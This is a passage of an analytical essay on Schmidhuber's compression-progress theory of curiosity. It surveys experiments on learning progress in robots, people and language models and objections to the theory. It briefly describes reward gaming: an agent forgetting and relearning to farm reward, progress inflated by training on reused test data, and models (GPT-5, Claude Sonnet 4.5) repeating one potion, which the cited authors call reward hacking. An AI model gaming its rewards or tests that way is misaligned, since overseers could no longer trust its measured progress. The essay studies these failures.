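While the robot works on a fixed recording h, its rewards form a telescoping sum, in which all the middle terms cancel. With four successive compressors p₀ to p₃,

[C(p₀, h) − C(p₁, h)] + [C(p₁, h) − C(p₂, h)] + [C(p₂, h) − C(p₃, h)] = C(p₀, h) − C(p₃, h)

The total reward is the first code length minus the last, however many steps the robot takes in between. For the melody, it is 100 − 75, or 25 bits. The total can never exceed the first code length minus the recording's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the recording. No general method can compute this complexity. A robot that has nearly reached the limit has to find new data to earn much more.

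A growing history changes the sum slightly. Each new observation adds its surprise to the record, and learning then takes bits away. If the cost of describing the compressor stays fixed, the total reward over the agent's life is

(sum of all surprises as they occurred) − (bits needed to record the whole history with the final compressor)

A random change among 16 television channels adds 4 bits to both the first and second terms, so it contributes nothing to the total.

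These results hold only if the agent also loses reward when its compressor gets worse. Neural networks often forget old material when they train on new material. Suppose the robot learns the layout of the kitchen and saves 10 bits, then trains on the spare room and forgets the kitchen, which makes its record 10 bits longer. If it then relearns the kitchen, its rewards are +10, −10 and +10, for a total of 10 bits. If the designer replaces negative rewards with zero, the total becomes 20 bits. The robot could then keep forgetting and relearning the kitchen indefinitely, collecting 10 bits each round without ever knowing more than it did after the first.

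Schmidhuber's 1991 design already avoided this, because it added up positive and negative changes in the model's reliability. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) tests the effect of leaving out the negative changes. The signed rewards added up to −0.072 (± 0.042), which matched the overall change in the model's performance. With the negative values removed, the rewards added up to 1.417 (± 0.088), so an agent would have kept receiving rewards while its model got slightly worse.

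The same paper scores progress on a sealed audit, which is test data kept apart from the stream the agent learns from. In two settings, progress was between 29 and 30 on the stream but only 0.72 to 0.74 on the audit, and in a third setting the audit score was slightly negative. This is a problem for Schmidhuber's definition, which scores the compressor on the agent's own history. Penalising longer models discourages memorising, but an agent that chooses its own data can still get very good at recording an unrepresentative part of the world. A separate test set does not solve this if the agent can train on it. When the model trained directly on a test set that the experimenters reused, its apparent progress was about 2.39, but fresh test data showed a loss.

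### From prediction error to compression

Schmidhuber reached this definition in stages. He later called his 1990 reward for prediction error optimistic, because it was based on the assumption that a model with a large error would improve.

The 1991 design added a second network, the confidence module, which learned the world model's usual error in each situation. The agent's reward was the fall in this expected error after a round of learning. Schmidhuber tested the design in a small world with 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly predictable. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. However, the paper compares the agent only with random exploration, which is a weak baseline.

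In 1995 Schmidhuber and his colleagues switched to rewarding information gain. The reward grew with the relative entropy between the predictor's probabilities before and after each new observation. Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits it takes to record data with the old probabilities when the new ones are correct. This links information gain directly to bits saved, though the two are not identical, as the coin example below shows.

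A 1997 design implemented curiosity as a betting game between two modules. Either module could propose an experiment, written as a program, and bet on its outcome. If the other module disagreed and accepted the bet, the system ran the program, and the loser gave its stake to the winner. A module could therefore gain only from a regularity that its opponent had not yet learned.

All of these systems worked with predictions. *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (Schmidhuber, 2006) still described a curious agent as one that improves a predictive world model and loses interest both in what it can predict and in what it expects to remain unpredictable. The 2007 and 2008 papers restated the idea in terms of compressing a stored history, and the 2010 paper combined the versions into one theory.

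The early systems all computed the reward from only part of the agent's history, as Schmidhuber acknowledges, because re-encoding the entire history takes longer as it grows. He suggests that an agent could do some of the re-encoding during periods of "sleep", but the reward would then arrive long after the action that earned it, making it harder for the agent to learn which actions to repeat. The reward from any one source also shrinks as the agent learns, and standard reinforcement learning algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best policy when that happens.

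### A coin of unknown bias

A coin gives the simplest case in which surprise, compression progress and information gain come apart. The agent doesn't know the coin's probability of landing heads, θ, and begins with a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After a heads and b tails, its probability that the next flip will be heads is

(a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

Before the first flip, the agent gives heads a probability of 1/2. If the coin lands heads, the surprise is −log₂(1/2), or 1 bit. The agent now gives heads a probability of 2/3, so it can record the same flip in −log₂(2/3), or 0.585 bits, which saves log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. This saving on the newest observation is sometimes called the description-length reward. On the first flip it equals Schmidhuber's reward, ignoring the bits needed to describe the predictor, because the history contains only that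 flip.

Information gain measures the shift in the agent's beliefs about θ. Before the flip, its belief is flat, with a density of 1 everywhere. Afterwards the density is 2θ, so high values of θ have become more likely. The relative entropy between the two is

∫₀¹ 2θ log₂(2θ) dθ = 1 − 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.279 bits

Now suppose the agent has seen 100 heads and 100 tails. It has good evidence that the coin is close to fair, and its probability of heads is 101/202, which is 1/2 again. If the next flip is heads, the probability rises only to 102/203. The table gives all the quantities in bits:

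| | First flip | Flip 201 |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 1 | 1 |
| Saving on the newest flip | 0.415 | 0.0071 |
| Saving on the whole history | 0.415 | 0.0036 |
| Information gain | 0.279 | 0.0036 |

At flip 201, surprise is as high as ever, but the other rewards have almost vanished. The saving on the whole history is about half the saving on the newest flip, because raising the probability of heads slightly shortens the code for each of the 101 heads but slightly lengthens the code for each of the 100 tails.

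The rule for a growing history also holds for the coin. The surprises of the first 200 flips add up to about 203.5 bits, whatever order the flips came in. The agent's final predictor gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each, so it records the flips in 200 bits. The agent has therefore collected about 3.5 bits of compression progress in total.

In these figures, the compressor is the agent's current probability of heads. A designer could instead count the whole learning rule as the compressor, including the instruction to update after every flip. That rule never changes, so the agent would never receive any reward. The designer therefore has to decide which part of the agent counts as the compressor and which part counts as the process that improves it.

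### Information gain and in-context learning

Of the rewards in the table, information gain has the strongest theoretical case, because it measures how fast the agent reduces its uncertainty about how its environment works. It is also the hardest to compute, because the agent would need a probability for every way the environment might work and would have to update all of them after each observation. Learning progress avoids this, but usually requires retraining a neural network repeatedly within a single episode.

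In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) tried to use in-context learning as a shortcut. This is the ability of large sequence models, including language models, to adapt their predictions to the data in their input without changing their weights. The researchers trained such a model on many randomly chosen environments of one type and then froze it. They could then measure how much an observation helps by comparing the model's predictions with and without it in the input. A separate policy learned to choose actions that earned high rewards.

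They analysed three rewards. The first was surprise. The second was the description-length reward from the coin example, which scores only the newest observation, not the whole history. The third, which they devised, can be called the future-prediction reward. It is the total improvement in the model's predictions for the rest of the episode when the current observation is included in the model's input rather than masked.

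For surprise, they proved that

expected surprise = information gain + irreducible noise

The noise term is the randomness that would remain if the agent knew exactly how the environment worked. For the first coin flip, the equation is 1 = 0.279 + 0.721. At flip 201, it is 1 = 0.0036 + 0.9964, so nearly all the surprise is noise. The equation assumes the in-context learner makes the best possible predictions. A real learner has some error, which adds to the surprise, so the agent also gets rewarded for situations its model predicts badly.

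Their main negative result is that no reward calculated from a finite number of the learner's predictions equals information gain, on average, in all environments. A lamp that may switch on or off at each step shows why. In one version, the agent knows that the probability of a switch is 0.25. In another, the probability is either 0.05 or 0.45, and the agent considers both equally likely. An ideal learner gives the first switch a probability of 0.25 in both versions, so any reward based on that prediction has the same average value in both. But the first step gives the agent no information about the switch probability in the first version, and about 0.17 bits in the second. A longer series of predictions would distinguish these two versions, but the proof shows that for any finite number of predictions, there is another pair of environments that have different information gain and can't be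 distinguished.

The future-prediction reward has two errors. The first makes it too high, because the current observation helps to predict the next one even when there is nothing left to learn. If the robot sees that it is in the kitchen, it can predict that its next image will show the kitchen too, however well it already knows the flat. The second makes the reward too low, because the rest of the episode may be too short to reveal everything the robot learned from the observation. Longer episodes remove the second error but not the first. The researchers show that a reward of this kind could approach information gain if it skipped the near future and scored an unlimited stretch of the distant future, but they consider this impractical.

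The proof doesn't apply to the description-length reward, but an in-context learner generally can't compute that reward. The agent would have to use what it knows after an observation to predict that same observation again from the situation before it. The learner only predicts what follows the latest situation in its input.

### When each observation is a separate experiment

Both problems are easier in what statisticians call experimental design, where each outcome depends on the agent's action and on the unknown facts, but not on the previous outcome. Examples include flipping a coin and choosing where to take a measurement. Exploring a flat is different because what the robot sees next depends on the room it is in.

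In these settings the current observation no longer helps to predict the next one except by teaching the agent something, so the first error in the future-prediction reward disappears. The in-context learner can also compute the description-length reward, by predicting what would happen if the agent repeated its last action. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that information gain lies between the two on average:

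future-prediction reward ≤ information gain ≤ description-length reward

For the first coin flip, the information gain is 0.279 bits and the upper bound is 0.415. The lower bound is 0.082 bits if one more flip follows and 0.223 if ten follow, and it approaches 0.279 as the episode gets longer. The upper bound approaches the information gain only as both go to zero, and for the coin, the ratio of the upper bound to the information gain grows from about 1.5 at the first flip to about 2 at flip 201. An agent trained on the upper bound can still learn which actions are informative, even though the bound overstates the information gain from all of them.

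The researchers tested the three rewards in three experimental-design environments. In the first, the agent had to learn an unknown function over a square area by measuring it at chosen points. The area was divided like a checkerboard, with very noisy measurements on half of the tiles and almost exact ones on the other half. Agents rewarded for surprise preferred the noisy tiles, and their data were less useful for predicting the function than data from random measurements. As training went on, their reward rose while the quality of their data fell. Agents trained on the other two rewards did as well as agents trained directly on the final test score. The researchers could also calculate information gain exactly in this environment, and those two rewards differed from it by just the amounts the theory predicts.

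The second environment was the code-breaking game Mastermind, with seven positions, six colours and eight guesses. Without noise, all three rewards worked about as well as training for the task itself. The theory implies this, since surprise equals information gain when nothing is random. The researchers then added noise by having the game replace one particular colour, wherever it appeared in a guess, with a random colour before giving feedback. Surprise now did worse than random guessing, while the other two rewards still did well.

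In the third, Alchemy, the agent had to discover how potions transform stones. Without noise, the surprise and future-prediction rewards both did well, and the description-length reward did somewhat worse. When one type of stone gave random results, the surprise reward again did worse than random play, and the future-prediction reward did best.

These experiments are good evidence against surprise as a reward in noisy settings, but they test the alternatives under favourable conditions. The researchers chose environments that fit their positive result, and trained each in-context learner on the same type of environment that the agent would explore. A curious policy gathers unusual data, and the learner's predictions can become unreliable when that data differs from its training data. Existing language models could supply broader knowledge, but Elmoznino and colleagues caution that these models'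 probabilities are often poorly calibrated. The method also calculates rewards at the end of each episode, whereas Schmidhuber's agent has a single life and a history that keeps growing.

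## Experiments on learning progress in machines and people

An agent can calculate surprise from a single observation, but to measure learning progress it has to compare its errors in similar situations at two different times. Suppose the table-clearing robot badly predicts where a rolling cup will stop, then turns to a blank wall and predicts the next image perfectly. Its error has fallen even though it has learned nothing. Designers usually avoid this problem by grouping similar experiences and measuring progress within each group.

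### A robot on a play mat

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, built a robot that formed these groups itself. They put it on a baby's play mat with toys that it could learn to bite or bash. Their mechanism, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, has five steps:

1. The robot stores each experience as a record of what it sensed, what it did and what it sensed next.
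2. All the records start in one region. When a region holds too many, the program splits it in two, choosing the cut that makes the outcomes on each side as alike as possible. It might, for example, separate biting with a toy in front from biting at empty air.
3. Each region has its own predictor, and the program keeps a list of that predictor's errors.
4. Learning progress in a region is the fall in its average error between an earlier stretch of the list and the latest one.
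5. The robot usually takes the action that it expects to lead to the region with the most progress. Occasionally it acts at random.

The robot moved at random at first. Then it concentrated on one kind of movement at a time, such as turning its head or biting, without aiming at a suitable object. Later it directed its movements at the toys, and eventually it bit the toy it could bite and bashed the one it could bash.

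Nobody programmed this order. *The Playground Experiment*, an earlier paper on the robot by Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, attributes it to the robot's focus on situations that are neither too predictable nor too unpredictable. Simple movements give quick progress, and once the robot can predict their results, it makes more progress with harder ones. But the designers had chosen a few movements and sensor readings for the robot, which made useful regions easier to find. An order from easy to hard is also weak evidence that children learn the same way, since many other ways of learning would produce it.

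### Choosing among 25,000 goals

Splitting experience into regions works when a few numbers describe each situation, but it doesn't suit goals written in ordinary language, which have no obvious dimensions to split along. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) used a language model to work out which goals are alike. Their agent was itself a small language model, with 248 million parameters, playing Little-Zoo, a text game in which it can pick things up, water seeds to grow plants and use what it has grown to raise animals.

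The agent had 25,000 goals to choose from, each combining an instruction with a set of available objects. About 20,000 were impossible, such as growing a lion when there was no water to grow the plants it depends on. About 4,000 only required picking something up. About 800 involved growing plants, 175 raising herbivores and 25 raising carnivores.

A second copy of the language model learned to predict the agent's chance of success at any goal. The program kept older versions of this predictor and measured progress on a goal as the absolute difference between the new prediction and an old one, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.5 counted as 0.3. The agent chose some goals at random, a share that fell from 100% to 20%, and chose the rest in proportion to their measured progress. Success at one goal also changed the predictions for similar goals, so the agent didn't have to try all 25,000.

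Gaven and colleagues trained the agent for 500,000 attempts and repeated the experiment with eight random seeds. With MAGELLAN, the agent reached at least 90% success in every category, but it failed to when it chose goals at random or tracked progress on each goal separately. An agent that tracked progress within groups defined by the researchers learned faster than the one using MAGELLAN. The researchers had grouped all the impossible goals together, so the agent could quickly dismiss them.

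The predictor also worked for goals the agent had never practised. Its estimates of success were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the researchers' groups and 0.53 for separate tracking.

Little-Zoo is deterministic, so these results don't show how MAGELLAN would cope with a noisy television. An agent that always fails at an impossible goal soon predicts failure and measures no progress. If success were random, the agent's estimate of its chance of success could keep rising and falling, and both movements would count as progress because MAGELLAN uses the absolute difference. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from their small model and controlled test to open-ended learning in the real world.

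Learning progress did less well in a similar game. In *WorldLLM*, Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025) used one language model to predict what would happen next and another to write hypotheses that might improve those predictions. A separate agent explored the game to collect evidence. They compared three rewards for this agent, scoring each by how much the predictions improved over training. A score of 0 means no improvement over a model without hypotheses, and 1 is the best possible.

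| How the agent explored | Moving onto an object | Growing a plant | Growing a large herbivore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for surprise | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Reward for progress on each single event | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Reward for progress within six groups of events | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Random actions | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

Learning progress on single events was too noisy to be a useful reward. The agent with this reward mostly gathered examples of simple movement, so the hypotheses explained little else. Rewarding progress within groups worked better, but the researchers had defined the groups by hand, and the improvement over random actions was small compared with the variation between runs.

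Surprise did best partly because of how the game describes events. Complex events have longer descriptions, which are harder for a language model to predict, so seeking surprise led the agent towards them. Levy and colleagues don't expect this pattern to hold in more complex environments, so their result doesn't overturn the case against surprise in noisy settings. It does show that learning progress can fail if the agent can't measure it reliably.

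MAGELLAN and WorldLLM both used the absolute value of progress, so getting worse counted as much as getting better. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that models of human and animal curiosity should do the same. If an agent begins to forget a skill, signed progress turns negative and steers the agent away from the skill when it needs practice, while absolute progress leads the agent back to it.

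But absolute values make the forgetting loophole worse, because a robot that keeps forgetting and relearning the kitchen would earn a reward for the forgetting too. This is harmless in MAGELLAN, which uses progress only to pick the next goal and rewards the agent for achieving it. WorldLLM used absolute progress as the reward, so an agent could in principle earn a reward by making the predictions worse.

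### People choosing what to learn

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that gave people a similar choice of activities. It analysed data from 382 people who played an online game with four families of cartoon monsters. In each trial, a person chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right. After 15 compulsory trials with each family, everyone had 250 trials to use as they wished. Each person received one dollar, whatever their score.

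In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food they preferred. In the second, they differed in two features, but only one affected their preference. In the third, their preference depended on both features. In the fourth, preferences were random, so nobody could learn them.

The researchers told 196 people to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 were free to do as they liked. The two groups divided their time as follows:

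| Family | Told to learn | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One feature, one distraction | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features combined | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

In the second group, which was not asked to learn anything, 52 of 186 people mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of 196 in the group told to learn. The group told to learn also spent more time on the random family than on any other. This looks like a human version of the noisy-TV problem, but it may have been a sensible response to the instructions, because people who expect a test and don't know that a family is random have good reason to practise where their score is lowest.

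To find out what guided the choices, Ten and colleagues fitted a model to each person. For each family, the model used the number of correct guesses in the last 15 tries and the change in performance within those 15. They compared models with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that is lower when a model fits better but rises with each extra parameter. The model with both quantities averaged 492, against 693 for random choice. It was the best model for 71% of the people told to learn and 74% of the others.

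This is evidence that progress affects people's choices, but the effect varied widely from person to person. For about four in ten people, the combined model was less than two AIC points ahead of its nearest rival, which is too little to choose between them confidently. The average weight on progress was also close to zero, at 0.06 in the group told to learn and 0.08 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both. Many people must therefore have had negative weights, meaning they tended to avoid families in which their performance was improving. The model can fit well despite the near-zero average because progress affected people's choices in opposite directions.

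The instructions affected how people responded to their error rates but made no measurable difference to the weight on progress. People told to learn tended to choose families they did badly at, with an average weight of −0.23 on correct guesses, while the others preferred families they did well at, with a weight of 0.26.

The researchers then compared people whose choices mainly followed progress with people who mainly sought out high error rates. In the first group, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% in the second. After about 80 trials, the error-seekers increasingly chose the random family over the hardest learnable one. The theory predicts this, but the experiment didn't assign people to these strategies, so skill could explain part of the difference. Someone who happens to be good at the hardest family will make progress there, and if they stay, the model will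 classify them as following progress.

Measuring progress over 15 guesses is also imprecise. If someone guesses at random, their success rate in the first seven trials will differ from their rate in the next eight by about 20 percentage points on average. The person's own sense of whether they are learning may be more accurate than the model's estimate.

Other studies support a role for learning progress. Poli and colleagues let people move between environments with learnable but noisy sequences of events, and people were more likely to stay where they were making more progress. Gaven and colleagues cite this research, along with three other studies from 2023 and 2024, as confirmation that people monitor their progress when choosing goals. But Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who helped to develop the theory, co-wrote both the monster study and MAGELLAN, so support from unconnected laboratories would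 be stronger evidence. By contrast, novelty best explained people's choices in the experiment with 50 random pictures.

These results are hard to compare because researchers don't agree on what learning progress is. *The Curious U* points out that the theory has no standard specification and that several calculations could count as progress. Ten and colleagues used the recent change in a person's score, while other researchers ask people what they expect. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* describes work by Liquin and Lombrozo, who found that people may become curious when they judge that further exploration is likely to teach them something. Someone opening a new textbook can have that expectation before making any progress, so a theory based only on past improvement can't explain their curiosity, although one based on expected improvement can.

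### Language models choosing their own goals

People often learn things without being paid for it. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do the same. They compared data from 175 people with data from five models, each run 50 times.

The task was a game about brewing potions. In each of 144 trials, the player chose one of six potions and then tried to find its recipe, which was a sequence of two or four ingredients. Some of the longer recipes built on the shorter ones. A surprise test followed, with each potion coming up four times. People received nothing extra for learning the recipes, so any effort to learn them was largely intrinsic. The models played a text version, with the record of their earlier choices in the prompt. The average results were:

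| Player | Correct when choosing freely | Correct in the test | Chose the same potion again |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% |

In at least half of its runs, GPT-5 chose the same potion for all 144 trials. Once it had found the recipe, it succeeded every time, but knowing one recipe out of six earns only 17% on the test. An agent seeking learning progress would have switched to another potion, because brewing a known one again teaches it nothing. Molinaro and colleagues call this repetition reward hacking, although nobody had offered the models a reward for successful potions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive but rarely found a recipe, and the potion it chose most was always the first on the list.

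Gemini 2.5 Pro explored and learned nearly every recipe. But its runs varied less from one another than human players did, and it rarely used the most common human strategy, trying ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people, switched potions more often than people did and learned little.

The researchers varied the set-up to see whether the result depended on it. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step raised its test score only to 32%, and telling models to act like the human participants made little difference. Replacing the potions with invented words did not change the overall pattern. The conclusions also held when a newer model, GPT-5.4, played the on-screen version that people had used.

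Molinaro and colleagues did not fit a learning-progress model to the language models' choices, so they can't say whether Gemini explored to learn or for some other reason. In the main comparison, GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort. The four general-purpose models are no longer their developers' newest, and Gemini and GPT-5 differed so much that the results are a poor guide to what later models will do.

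### Practice without rewards

In the 1920s and 1940s, Hugh Blodgett and Edward Tolman reported that rats that had wandered through a maze without food quickly found their way once food appeared. Tolman called this latent learning. In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in language models with up to 8 billion parameters.

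The researchers adapted a standard training method in which a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. In the unrewarded phase, the program gave every answer the same score, whether it was right or wrong. The model therefore trained on its own answers, within limits on how far it could change.

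Average scores on six mathematics benchmarks rose for all six models tested, from a gain of 2.4 percentage points for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 12.9 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Scores were only 0.4 to 3.1 points higher when the unrewarded phase came before training with rewards than when rewards were used throughout. On tasks that involve operating a computer or phone, a 3-billion-parameter model improved greatly, while a 7-billion-parameter model gained little and sometimes got worse.

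These averages probably overstate the benefit. The researchers reported each model's best average benchmark score during training, which favours chance peaks. The averages also give all six benchmarks equal weight, although some are very short. Most of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's gain came from one benchmark, where its score rose from 20% to 32.5%.

The comparison with rats is also loose. A rat in a maze sees new corridors, but these models saw only their own answers and received no new information about mathematics. Their gains may reflect more consistent use of what they already knew. The researchers' proof that unrewarded training helps assumes something close to this, since it requires that the model's changes from its starting point already favour better answers. The models also received no reward for surprise or progress, so the experiment doesn't test curiosity as an intrinsic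 reward.

### Five requirements for a curious agent

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that researchers use the word "curiosity" too loosely for agents built on language models. Schmidhuber is one of the authors, and their definition draws heavily on his work. They set out four requirements for a curious agent and a fifth for one that is curious in an open-ended way. They also propose tests for the first four:

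| Requirement | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| Predict how the environment will respond to the agent's actions | The agent predicts the result of an action, and the tester compares this with what happens |
| Improve those predictions from current observations | Errors on new cases fall by more than they do for an agent that did not see the observations |
| Choose actions for what they are expected to teach | The agent prefers the more informative of two equally useful actions, and stops doing so when the tester removes its intrinsic signal |
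| Keep the improvement | Predictions stay accurate after the tester clears the model's input but leaves its stored memory, and get worse if the memory goes too |
| Choose what to investigate | None |

The paper gives the example of an agent studying a new material. A random explorer generates many hypotheses, tests them in any order and records the failures. A curious agent works out what each hypothesis predicts, runs the experiment that would best tell them apart, revises its hypotheses and uses the result to choose the next experiment.

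Amayuelas and colleagues think most current agents are closer to the first description. Once training ends, a language model's weights are fixed, and the same input always gives the same probabilities for the next word. Raising the randomness of its output, generating many answers and choosing the best, or searching through a tree of possible solutions changes only how a program samples from those probabilities. Retrieving documents changes only the input.

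They then apply the requirements to existing systems. Some signals that researchers call curiosity measure only the variety of the model's own output, so they fail the first requirement. Reflexion stores notes on past failures and Voyager stores reusable programs, but neither scores its predictions about the environment, so neither can choose actions to improve those predictions. Systems such as The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve do impressive research, but they don't meet the fifth requirement because people still define their problems.

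By this standard WorldLLM is curious in the narrower sense, because it revises written hypotheses and seeks out events that they predict badly. This shows a weakness in the third requirement, which is that the agent choose actions where its predictions are expected to improve. The paper also accepts prediction error as a measure of expected improvement, so an agent that keeps watching random noise on a television would meet this requirement. The requirement needs to exclude error that the agent cannot reduce.

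### Does in-context learning count?

The paper considers several objections, including that agents already interact with their environment by running commands and reading the results. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that interaction isn't enough, and cite a 2026 study by Engländer and colleagues which found that agents discover useful information but fail to act on it. Another objection is that reinforcement learning does change a model's weights. They answer that this normally happens during training, so it doesn't help an agent revise its predictions during a task.

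In-context learning is a more serious problem for their argument, because it can improve a model's predictions about the environment without changing its weights. Some researchers interpret it as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the model narrows down which of the patterns it learned in training fits the current case. Such an improvement could count as compression progress under Schmidhuber's definition.

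Amayuelas and colleagues concede that in-context learning can meet the first two requirements, with some limitations, but say it doesn't meet the next two by itself. A model can learn from whatever it sees without choosing actions in order to learn, and it loses the improvement when the observations drop out of its input. They see the in-context curiosity experiments by Elmoznino and colleagues as a step towards the third requirement, but say the approach works only where actions don't change the environment and doesn't preserve what the model has learned.

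This concession weakens the claim that agents merely sample from a fixed distribution. In the coin example, the agent learned about the coin by updating its counts of heads and tails, even though its formula never changed. A language model with fixed weights may similarly still be learning. The case against current agents therefore has to rest on the third and fourth requirements, which concern what agents do with their improved predictions.

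The fourth requirement may not be hard to meet. An agent could write what it has learned to a file and reread it after its input is cleared, and the proposed test would count that as keeping the improvement. It is harder to tell whether agents choose actions in order to learn. Amayuelas and colleagues say that better prompts can't make in-context learning meet this requirement, but they report no experiment testing this. Their own test is difficult to apply to an ordinary language model because it involves removing the agent's intrinsic signal, and such a model may have no separate signal to remove. They accept that when the relevant computation is hidden inside a model, we can conclude only that curiosity hasn't been demonstrated, not that the model has none.

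## Does compression progress match what people find interesting?

Schmidhuber uses compression progress to explain people as well as to guide machines. In Schmidhuber's view, jokes, music, paintings and scientific discoveries all appeal to us because they let us compress our experience better than we could a moment earlier. His argument has four premises:

1. People continually try to compress what they have experienced.
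2. Each improvement gives them an intrinsic reward in proportion to the bits it saves, and they feel this reward as fun.
3. They choose what to do, watch and listen to partly to get more of this reward.
4. Good jokes, music, art and science contain regularities that the audience doesn't yet know but can quickly learn.

He concludes that making art and paying attention to it are just by-products of this one drive. His premises support only the weaker claim that compression progress is one source of art's appeal. To reach his conclusion, he also has to show that other sources matter little.

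### Counting the bits in a joke

Schmidhuber analyses the joke that the "Four Big F's" drive all biological organisms: feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. After three words beginning with F, a reader expects a fourth. Say she gives "mating" a probability of 1/1024, so it takes 10 bits to record. She then realises that the writer has avoided a well-known F-word with the same meaning. If she had known this pattern, she would have given "mating" a probability of perhaps 1/4, which takes 2 bits. Finding the pattern saves her 8 bits, and the theory equates that saving with the fun of the joke. If the last word had been "Tuesday", she would have been just as surprised but would have found no pattern and saved no bits.

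Compression progress explains humour better than surprise alone, but it doesn't explain why saving bits is funny in some cases and not in others. As in Schmidhuber's joke, a child who hears that the "three Rs" are reading, writing and arithmetic meets a list that seems to break its own rule, then finds the pattern by ear, but few children laugh. The missing word in Schmidhuber's joke is rude, which probably matters, but the number of bits saved doesn't reflect this.

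Schmidhuber's account of music is more convincing. People want a song with a new pattern that they can pick up quickly, not one they have just heard ten times in a row or one so strange that it sounds like noise. Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop, but Schmidhuber observes that people who have studied its principles tend to like it more. The theory predicts this, because they can learn regularities that other listeners can't. Schmidhuber doesn't need the universal ideal ratio of order to complexity that earlier theorists looked for.

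He treats science the same way. Newton's law of gravity is short, and it lets us compress the record of every falling apple. A physicist can state exactly which regularity made this compression possible, whereas someone looking at a painting may feel the progress without knowing which of her memories have become easier to compress.

Schmidhuber excludes pleasures that have other causes, such as a hot bath on a cold day, a song that recalls a first kiss, or the praise and money an artist receives. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Someone who plays a favourite song for the hundredth time is probably learning very little from it. Schmidhuber could say that she still finds the song beautiful, though no longer interesting. But in his theory only interestingness is rewarding, so he needs some other reward to explain why she plays it again.

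In October 2009, Schmidhuber presented the theory at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting on the talk, objected that creativity and humour mostly do the opposite of stripping things down. For example, it argued that even if fractals help explain the appeal of Jackson Pollock's painting *Autumn Rhythm*, people admire the painting and not the equations. This partly misses Schmidhuber's point, since he thinks people enjoy finding a pattern in the full painting, not the resulting short description. The objection is stronger for people who keep going back to a painting they know well.

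### A seed worth a million bits

A pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns a small random number, its seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Moshe Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, describes a counterexample he credits to Steve Rayhawk. An agent observes a sequence of 2ⁿ bits generated from an unknown seed of n bits. It can't find any pattern, so it stores the whole sequence. When it later reads the seed, it can replace the sequence with the seed and a copy of the generator.

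With n = 20, the sequence is 1,048,576 bits long. The new record needs 20 bits for the seed, plus a fixed number for the generator. The agent has saved about a million bits, over 100,000 times as many as the reader saved on the joke. Every extra bit in the seed doubles the saving. Looks points out that most people would find this very uninteresting.

The objection fails if computing time doesn't count. The agent could then store only the first 20 or so bits of the sequence, along with a short program that tries every seed until one reproduces them. This record is about as short as one containing the seed, so reading the seed barely shortens it. However, the agent must be able to find such a program.

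The objection is also much weaker if the measure gives little weight to computing time. In the version of Schmidhuber's measure that includes running time, making a program twice as fast counts as a gain of one bit. Trying every 20-bit seed takes about 20 × 2²⁰ steps, while generating the sequence from a known seed takes about 2²⁰. Knowing the seed therefore makes the program about 20 times faster, a gain of log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. *Looks* shows that in general the gain grows only with the logarithm of n.

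That result depends on the sequence being enormously longer than its seed. Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the sequence still has about a million. Trying every seed now takes about 2¹³⁵ steps, compared with 2²⁰ if the agent knows the seed, so knowing the seed saves about 115 bits even when time is counted only logarithmically. No real agent could complete the search, because a computer that tested a billion billion seeds a second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all. A real agent would have to store the million bits in full until it read the seed, and its record would then shrink by nearly a million bits. This is why Looks thinks the objection returns for limited agents, the ones compression progress is supposed to guide.

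Schmidhuber's supporters could reply that people can't run a pseudorandom generator in their heads, so reading the seed doesn't help them remember the sequence, and the theory correctly predicts that they will be bored. This is a good defence of the theory as an account of people, but it implies that a machine able to run the generator would be fascinated. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) accept that what produces learning progress in a person need not produce it in an artificial system, because the two learn differently and know different things.

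### Hiding a pattern and revealing the key

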